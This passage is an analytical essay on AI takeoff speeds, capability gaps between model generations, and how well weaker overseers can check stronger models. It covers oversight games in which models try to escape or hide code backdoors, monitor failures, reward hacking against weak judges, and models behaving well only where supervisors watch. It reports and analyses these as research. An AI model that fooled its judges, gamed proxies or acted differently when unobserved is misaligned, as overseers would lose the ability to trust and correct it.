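The AI boom as a whole may have started in the same way. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text were already digital. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

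A stall gives alignment researchers more time, but then a harder problem. Whether they benefit overall depends on how much of the backlog goes into the next model. In the earlier example, a two-year stall gives 100 researchers 200 researcher-years to prepare, while inputs worth 12 points a year build up to a backlog of 24 points. Preparing for a jump of $g$ points takes $10+g^2$ researcher-years, so the researchers can keep up with a jump of at most 13.8 points, or about 57% of the backlog. If the whole backlog goes into the next model, they need 586 researcher-years and have about a third of that.

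There are good reasons to expect much less than the whole backlog. What accumulates depends on why progress stalled. Chips may pile up if researchers run out of ideas, but if chips are scarce, researchers can't test many of the ideas they may still have. If investors lose interest, companies may stop adding to either. Companies rarely leave expensive chips idle. While OpenAI's pretraining was flat, the industry put more effort into reinforcement learning, and capabilities kept rising. Second Thoughts describes the overhang behind the boom as giving way to a shortage of computing power by 2026, which would leave little spare hardware for a sudden jump.

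A developer can also release a backlog in stages, as gw thinks OpenAI did. It could split a 24-point gain across four models, each 6 points above the last. But if all four arrive within half a year, researchers face smaller gaps with only about six and a half weeks between models.

The capability indices show no break, which is evidence against overhang as a source of big jumps in general ability. Pachocki's account of mathematics is evidence on the other side. He says OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. An average over many benchmarks can rise smoothly while one ability appears abruptly, so an index can miss a gap that matters for alignment. A single new ability, such as competent deception, could account for most of the alignment requirement.

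### A wall followed by a new method

A stall in one method can end without any backlog, because developers find another. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had been disappointed by recent large training runs. OpenAI's Orion, intended as a successor to GPT-4, reportedly improved on earlier models far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Soon afterwards, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that major companies were turning to inference-time reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

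AI capabilities did not plateau, despite reports that gains from pretraining were slowing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, months before those reports, and connects the acceleration with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

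Some of the evidence for a wall was also about releases rather than models. Anthropic promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but did not release it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by Understanding AI, wrote that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company used it to generate training data for the smaller Sonnet. People inside the company could therefore study a model from a generation that outsiders thought was missing.

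The new method sped up progress more than it caused a single leap. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (opened in 2024) that OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its speed-up. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up is the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later, whereas METR attributes most of it to AI systems that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, a company can come out of a flat period in pretraining with its overall pace doubled for a year or more. By the identity, it must then have larger generational gaps, shorter intervals or both.

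The new method may itself have drawn on a kind of overhang, since the base model had contained an unused ability for some time. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and this led OpenAI to develop training that brought the ability out. Alignment researchers who test a model during a plateau should allow for the fact that later training can make the same base model far more capable.

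### Slow takeoff as early change

A plateau during takeoff can lengthen it by as long as the plateau lasts, but an earlier plateau delays the start, and any overhang that builds up in the meantime, such as unused computing power, could make takeoff faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used this reasoning to argue that building AI sooner leads to a slower takeoff, because less unused computing power will have accumulated. His argument fails if a chip shortage is holding back progress, or if companies use up new chips as fast as they get them.

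Christiano's slow takeoff is further from a plateau than the word "slow" suggests. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, it requires world output to double in four years, growing about 19% a year, before it doubles in one. Growth today is about 3% a year. He also expects an eight-year doubling, at 9% a year, before a two-year doubling, at 41%. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he locates the disagreement in what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. Merely very powerful AI might produce growth of 50% a year, and he thinks incredibly powerful AI would probably follow some years later, not months or decades.

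Slow takeoff in this sense requires large effects early, and a long plateau before takeoff suggests those effects have not begun. If the arrival date of far superhuman AI were fixed, a plateau would be evidence for a fast takeoff. For example, if capability had to rise by 60 points in five years, steady progress would be 12 points a year. If the first three years were flat, the last two would have to average 30 points a year.

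In his exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the fixed date. He replied that when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on how capability grows with further work, and that a slow curve should reach its high point later than a fast one. On this view, a plateau would only delay superintelligence. A forecaster confident about the date should therefore treat a plateau as a warning, while one unsure of it should mostly expect a delay.

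Yudkowsky also doubts that a fast takeoff would show up in output at all. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises a milder problem with the measure, which is that AI can develop gradually while its share of the economy is too small to affect the total. If an AI sector starts at 0.1% of the rest of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stays the same size, total output rises by less than 1% in the first year, 9% in the second and 82% in the third. The effect on output looks sudden even though the sector grows at a constant rate.

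The forecaster Tom Davidson's model shows how gradual progress can still be fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within another year. If a new model came out every month, each one in the first stage would add only about 2.2 percentage points to the share of jobs AI can do. The last stage would take a year at most. That is far longer than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which AI Impacts says he defines as minutes to days, but still too short for labour-intensive alignment work, which needs years.

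### Continuity in several dimensions

If smooth progress in one respect usually came with smooth progress in others, evidence about one of these conditions would also be evidence about the others. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* comes close to this view. Kulveit observes that people's assumptions about continuity in different dimensions seem strongly correlated, although someone could in principle expect both a smooth takeoff and a jump in how generally AI systems can reason.

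This correlation is among a forecaster's expectations, and it is weak evidence about the world. Kulveit guesses that the intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from specific observations, and says that someone who assumes a jump in one critical variable can often carry it over to others. A forecaster who expects every variable to change smoothly may therefore be applying a single guess to all of them without judging each separately.

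Continuity also puts no limit on the size of a gap, because a continuous curve can be arbitrarily steep. A limit requires a cap on the slope, which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. If capability never rises faster than *M* points a year, two models released *T* years apart can differ by at most *M* × *T*. With a cap of 12 points a year and half a year between models, the largest possible gap is 6 points. This firmly links slow takeoff to small gaps, provided developers don't wait longer between generations when progress is slow.

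Kulveit's essay distinguishes continuity over time from continuity over learning effort, and suggests that the jump made by DeepMind's Go-playing systems, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, was much less pronounced when measured against effort. Alignment teams need calendar time to do their work, so progress that is smooth relative to effort helps them little if a company suddenly multiplies the effort.

Two measures of progress at OpenAI, its index scores and its pretraining loss, sped up at different times. In 2024 the index scores began to rise twice as fast while the loss stayed nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but the index scores showed no matching change in trend. Predicting a change in one measure from a change in the other would have failed both times.

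## Generational gaps and the ability to check outputs

If a new model is only slightly stronger than its predecessor, the predecessor may still be able to check its work. Small generational gaps would then make it more likely that outputs can be verified. Some alignment plans rely on this. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay reconstructing the case for OpenAI's strategy, describes that strategy as "using GPT-5 to align GPT-6". The argument is that evaluating alignment research is much easier than doing it, so people can build a safe assistant that helps them build a slightly better one, and so on. One reader replied that people can evaluate such work for now, but that nobody has a way to do it once the AI is smarter than people.

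The reply identifies a real weakness, because human checkers don't improve with each generation. Ten small gaps leave a person as far behind the latest model as one large gap would. Small gaps help only if each model checks the next on people's behalf.

### Rating overseers and their targets

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to evade it. After playing models against one another in both roles, they gave each model separate Elo ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

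$$P(\text{Guard wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Skill at a particular game differs from general capability, for which the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They link the two with a line that is flat, then rises, then is flat again:

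$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+m\,(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Below a general capability of $g_1$, the player is too weak to play, like a toddler at chess. Above $g_2$, more capability adds no skill, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between the two, each extra point of general capability adds *m* points of skill. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game played by programs that models wrote.

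They then fitted such lines to four oversight games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a target 400 points above the first trusted model in general capability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Success at a gap of 400 | Skill that rises faster with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard's |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Guard's |
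| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Houdini's |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Guard's |

Success generally falls further as the target gets stronger. The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

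A gap of 400 points is also larger than the full spread of models in the study, which ranged from 1103 to 1377 (274 points), so the estimates extend the fitted lines beyond anything the researchers tested. Successive versions within a product line were much closer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 85 points above Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was 24 points above Llama 3 8B. At those rates, 400 points would take about 5 to 17 generations.

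The slopes show when a smaller gap helps. Suppose the Guard has general capability *g*, the Houdini is *s* points stronger, and both are on the rising parts of their lines. The Guard's advantage in the game is then

$$E_G-E_H=c+(m_G-m_H)\,g-m_H\,s,$$

where *c* is a constant for the game and $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the two slopes. For a given Guard, shrinking the gap by one point is worth $m_H$ points of advantage. In Debate and Wargames that slope was close to zero, so the Guard's own capability mattered and the Houdini's hardly did. In Backdoor Code the Houdini's slope was the steeper one. Oversight would therefore get harder as both models improved, even if the gap between them stayed the same.

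It is doubtful how far these slopes apply outside the games. The models played the villain because they were prompted to, and acting out an escape is very different from escaping. The flaws they tried to hide were often obvious to people. Stronger models produced more flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models.

### One large step or several small ones

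In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues count the process as a success only if every step succeeds. When both slopes equal 1, their formula can be written as

$$P(n)=\left(1+10^{(D/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n},$$

where *D* is the total gap in general capability, *n* is the number of equal steps, and *a* is the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini of the same general capability. For a total gap of 1,200 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

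| Guard's advantage at equal capability | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 14.0% |
| 800 | 9.1% | 75.1% | 83.0% | 80.9% |

If the Guard has a 400-point advantage, a single 1,200-point leap almost always fails. Dividing the leap into six steps of 200 points gives each step a 76% chance of success and all six together a 19.2% chance. With twelve steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but the chance of passing all twelve falls to 14.0%. This Guard would lose one game in 11 even with no gap at all, so smaller steps cannot remove the risk, and beyond some point they increase it because each added step is another chance to fail.

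Engels and colleagues prove that if the Guard has no advantage against an equal opponent, a single step is better than several small ones, although it is nearly hopeless at this distance. Nested oversight therefore needs a kind of check that favours the overseer before keeping the gaps small can help. That advantage must be large, because a 90% chance of passing six checks requires each to succeed 98.3% of the time, which takes a lead of about 700 rating points over the model being checked.

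The formula also treats the steps as independent, so the product will be too low if the same strengths help at every step. But a Guard with a subtle flaw may be worse at checking its successor, and the researchers warn that such dependencies could compound errors as well as reduce them.

At the same overall pace, smaller gaps also mean more checks per year. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the half-life of control, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each round of oversight has a 2% chance of failing irreversibly, the half-life is 34 rounds. That is 17 years with a round every six months, but less than three years with monthly rounds. A developer who moved from six-monthly to monthly releases would need each check to be about six times less likely to fail to keep the half-life at 17 years.

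### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to find

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate evasion. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

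Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which partly compensates for their mistakes being harder to catch. If the weaker model is wrong half the time and 68% of its errors are caught, 16% of its solutions are wrong but pass the check. To do as well, the stronger model would have to be wrong no more than about 19% of the time.

Improving the checker has limits too. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's ability to check rose almost linearly with its ability to solve. On hard problems it rose little, and in mathematics it levelled off at around 65%, where 50% is chance. When the solver was strong, replacing a small checker with GPT-4o helped little. So bringing the overseer closer in ability to the model it oversees works best on problems of medium difficulty, and frontier research is mostly outside that range.

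Training makes checking harder, because a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a weaker judge, Flash Lite. Without debate, the model quickly learned to fool the judge. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. Even with the critic, the model exploited a weaker judge faster, but an extra round of debate, which takes more computing time, made up for the wider gap.

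A gap can be useful, since the stronger model can also serve as a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with only the model that gave the answer. One of those three was close to the generational case, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 judging its successor, Opus 4.6. Alone, Opus 4.5 could solve 29% of the problems and Opus 4.6 could solve 61%.

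In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the debate added nothing. A very small gap may also leave a judge with a critic that has no more knowledge than it does. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also cite earlier work finding that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise, so a gap has two opposing effects.

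### What monitors miss for other reasons

Some failures of oversight have little to do with capability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, a study from September, tested nine models as safety monitors. Each had to decide from a transcript whether an assistant had disclosed another customer's data. A monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on leaks and on clean transcripts, can be at most

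$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much transcripts with leaks differ from clean ones. It runs from 0, when the two kinds look exactly alike, to 1, when they never overlap. At 0, no monitor can beat a coin toss, however intelligent it is.

At 1, the leaks were obvious (for example, a blood type given as a delivery address). A 20-line program caught every one, while the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu found no detectable relation between a model's capability and how far it fell short (a rank correlation of 0.15, with *p* = 0.71). But with nine models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.7 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its most capable monitors, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also well behind the best models of 2026.

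Xu added one sentence telling seven of the monitors to ask whether the value was of the right kind for the field, and this had a far larger effect than any difference between models. Their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the shortfall. After seeing this result, Xu withdrew an earlier claim that the shortfall was independent of capability, and capability may still explain some of what remains. The experiment also tests only half of the link, because the leaks came from a random procedure and could not become subtler as a stronger target's might.

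Gorbett and Jana (2026) found similarly mixed results in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, which used one model's surprise at another's answer as a warning that the answer was wrong. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, how well the warning worked was unrelated to the capability gap, and a different model of the same size worked well as the checker. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker helped. The models were small and the checker was usually the stronger of the two, so the results provide little evidence about how well a weak overseer can check a strong model.

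### Learning from a weaker teacher

If a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a weak supervisor's flawed judgements, small gaps would matter less. Burns and colleagues proposed testing this in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalization. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, they trained a model of about GPT-4's level on labels from one of about GPT-2's level. The student did better than its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the difference between them. Researchers express this as the performance gap recovered:

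$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Later theory explains when this should work. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simple type of neural network the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would quarter the student's. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites a 2025 study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even when the capability gap was large.

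In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic set nine AI agents to work on the problem, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging which chat replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their best method also carried over to mathematics and code, but a second one failed on code. When the team adapted another of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects that the way they elicited the model's judgements was poor, so the method may still work at that scale.

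Calculating the PGR requires true labels, which nobody will have for outputs that people can't check. Low error on familiar examples is only weakly reassuring, because *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a teacher's confident mistakes do much more damage when the student meets unfamiliar data. The danger may also grow with the capability gap. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier research in which strong models appeared aligned where their weak supervisors could see and misbehaved elsewhere, more so as the gap widened.

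### How the link varies by task

The link is clearest in mathematics and code, where mistakes can be proven. Even there, a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that on frontier mathematics, models judged the steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they got the steps right. This is a low bar, since a checker that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the solver. Most of this research also measures only whether the checker is right, not whether checking takes few enough resources to make the output verifiable.

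Some tasks allow a safe default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. For such tasks, Overman and Bayati (2026) show in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that weak overseers can hold a stronger agent's failures near a chosen rate. A wide gap between overseer and agent would then mostly make the agent less useful, because it would fall back on the default more often.

The evidence is mixed for questions that call for expertise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left them wrong about two times in five. Hearing a single AI adviser didn't help. AI judges were closer to the debaters in ability,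 but their results were less consistent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be chance. The people had more room to improve, but a smaller gap in ability didn't guarantee a larger benefit.

People can also fail without noticing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervising AI coding agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A less capable agent could have left the same defect, so smaller generational gaps would not have solved this problem.

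Alignment research is often like this, and Xu's work provides an example. Two frontier models reviewed an early version of the test and approved all 40 of its scenarios as free of clues. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a pattern that a monitor could exploit without understanding anything. Correcting the bias overturned three of the study's findings. The reviewers needed a suitable check more than they needed to be closer in ability to whoever wrote the scenarios. A forecaster who learns that generational gaps will be small should therefore become noticeably more confident that models' mathematics and code will be checkable, but only slightly more confident that their alignment research will be.

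## Verifiable tasks as a cause of faster progress

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and code, where mistakes are easiest to prove, partly because developers can train a model on whatever a computer can check. Verifiable outputs let alignment researchers get through more work, but they can also speed up capabilities, which makes a plateau or a slow takeoff less likely. The strength of this negative correlation depends on what "verifiable" means.

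### Training against a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human ratings with an automatic check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

Each training question comes with a verifier, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. The model writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives answer *i* a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

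$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer scores 1.73 and each failing answer scores −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the question doesn't contribute to training.

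A model can therefore learn only from questions that it sometimes gets right, and automatic checks widen that range by making it practical to grade many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem. Eight attempts will include a success less than 1% of the time, but 1,000 attempts will include one 63% of the time. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the usual number at hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. He adds that developers need huge amounts of expert human work in each skill to give the model some initial chance of success, so an automatic check is not enough by itself.

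The check can be surprisingly unreliable. If a verifier passes a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, and these errors are random, they multiply the learning signal by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

As long as *J* is above zero, the model should still learn in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. The small model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance for reversed rewards varies.

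A checker's errors are much worse when a model can learn to trigger them. When a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, so a checker can also become less reliable as models improve. A checker can therefore be good enough to improve capabilities for a while but still be too easy to fool for safety work.

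### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He calls this verifier's law and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. According to Wei, a task is better suited to training when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Such tasks allow many training updates, each carrying a lot of information.

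Wei's main evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Progress on those tasks could have been slow, or people may not have measured it.

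People can also make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests saves reading a program line by line. Wei considers being able to verify solutions equivalent to being able to create a training environment. So an engineer who writes tests to help people trust a model's code has also produced material for training a stronger model. If a developer keeps those tests out of training, they don't contribute to faster progress, but the developer gives up a commercial advantage.

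The link is weaker for outputs that only people can check. Labour-intensive alignment requires checking to take much less work than production, whereas Wei's second property requires a check to take seconds. A result that took a year to produce and takes a researcher one day to check is verifiable for alignment purposes. But it is nearly useless for RLVR, because training on 1,000 tasks with 100 attempts each would require 100,000 checks, or about 400 researcher-years.

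### Tasks that developers can repeat

Patel adds to Wei's list the condition that developers must be able to repeat the task easily from the same starting point. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel asked why AI had progressed much more slowly at computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and applications, than at coding and mathematics. It is easy to check whether an order on a shopping site went through, but a real shop would detect and block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. In coding, by contrast, a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program.

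Developers can get around this by building copies of popular websites and applications, which takes a lot of labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write accurate copies itself, so progress in one checkable field could make another field trainable. This example doesn't isolate repeatability as the cause, because Patel also mentions that models see less high-quality visual data in early training and that video quickly fills their context window.

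Practicing on a copy of a website won't help a model learn to win an election or build a company. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same events a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Some safety questions are similar, such as whether a safeguard will hold up through a year of real use. People can check the answer at the end of the year, but a developer gets only one result to learn from, which does little to speed up training.

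### A proof that machines could check before people could understand it

An output may be verifiable because a machine can check it, because people can understand it, or because it shows whether an AI system is aligned. A machine could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, well before people could understand it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could digest that much code, but a computer can check whether the proof is correct.

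The verdict on Levent Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him describing the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

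At one line a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 142 years to read the original proof. On 25 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a compact version of about 76,000 lines, which would take less than eight months to read. They also published a version meant to be more readable, which is about four times as long. Machine checking helped because it lets researchers confirm after every change that the proof still works.

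Understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took longer than checking it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, covers mathematician Michael Rubinstein's 15-step explanation of the core argument and two full accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on the full accounts, and no independent person had yet fully reviewed them.

Neither the proof nor the explanations show what the AI that found the proof would do in other situations. The people who checked the proof therefore ran their tools on an inert export, since the original files could have contained malicious code even if the proof was correct.

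Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks of formal mathematics and related tasks produced 4,833 findings, including statements with no real content and others that nobody could prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities could settle whether a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, because the hypothesis is precise and familiar, but there is no comparable statement of what it would mean for a model never to deceive its users.

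| Output | Can a machine check it? | Can people understand it? | Does it show whether a model is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Riemann proof | Yes | Not as released | No |
| Short proof in ordinary language | Not directly | Yes | No |
| Score on a deception benchmark | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Argument that a model is safe to release | No | Yes | Yes, if it is sound |

The speed of recent progress in mathematics fits verifier's law. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a language model first solved a fairly famous problem in May 2026. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Better pretraining and more computing power also contributed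 in 2026, so these dates don't show how much of the acceleration came from automatic checking.

### Feedback and judgement in alignment research

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a task. Most experimental work is harder to evaluate because researchers must interpret results and choose the next experiment, but they can test predictions. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles biology or physics in this way, and that people have a good record of judging such work. Formal methods, such as mathematical proof, also give clear feedback.

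Conceptual research is much harder to verify. It includes theories of what an agent is, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and overall strategies for making it safe. People can think and argue about these questions, but often they can't settle them by experiment before they have to act. Carlsmith considers the human record on such questions fairly weak, and notes that experts disagree even about which existing alignment research is good.

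He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as top human alignment researchers mostly through experimental work, and that this AI could then help with the conceptual questions. But deciding whether to trust such an AI is also partly a conceptual problem, because someone has to combine many different results into a judgement of risk.

Alignment researchers already benefit from RLVR's central advantage, which is that ideas can be scored quickly. In a 2026 follow-up to Wen and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public benchmarks. On deception it closed 85%, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours Claude because it could test and revise its ideas and the researchers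 could not, but this difference also indicates how valuable fast feedback is.

Anthropic concedes that its measures are only proxies for misalignment in real use. The earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues also had a gap between proxy and goal. They wanted their agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and choosing it required no supervision from the weak model. A high score obtained this way would not have been evidence about how to supervise stronger AI. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck will move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

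Carlsmith finds some reassurance in two points: capabilities research also involves judgement, so poor evaluation slows it down too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to find better evaluation methods. But he cautions that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than other sciences, and that better methods could arrive after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, when little time remains to use them.

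### Uneven skills and the speed of takeoff

If RLVR mainly improves checkable skills, AI could become excellent at mathematics while remaining mediocre at much else. Wei predicts such a "jagged edge", and Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. General takeoff might then be slow because the weaker skills would limit it.

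There is good evidence that AI skills are uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) looks at software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It estimates that in March 2026 public models could complete such tasks half the time, even when the tasks would take a person between a month and several years. That is about 20 times longer than on METR's more varied set of tasks; the author had expected a factor of four. Easy checking helps a model while it works as well as during training, because it can write tests, find its mistakes and keep fixing them. These projects are also often easy to divide into parts, which may explain some of the difference. The author finds that judgement is improving considerably more slowly.

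Whether this slows takeoff depends on how much AI research itself requires judgement. Redwood Research regards most of that research as outside the easy category, because it needs expensive experiments or good taste in ideas, and expects a moderate speed-up before other work becomes the bottleneck. Even so, the author roughly doubled their estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to just under 30%, partly because of AI's strong performance on checkable tasks.

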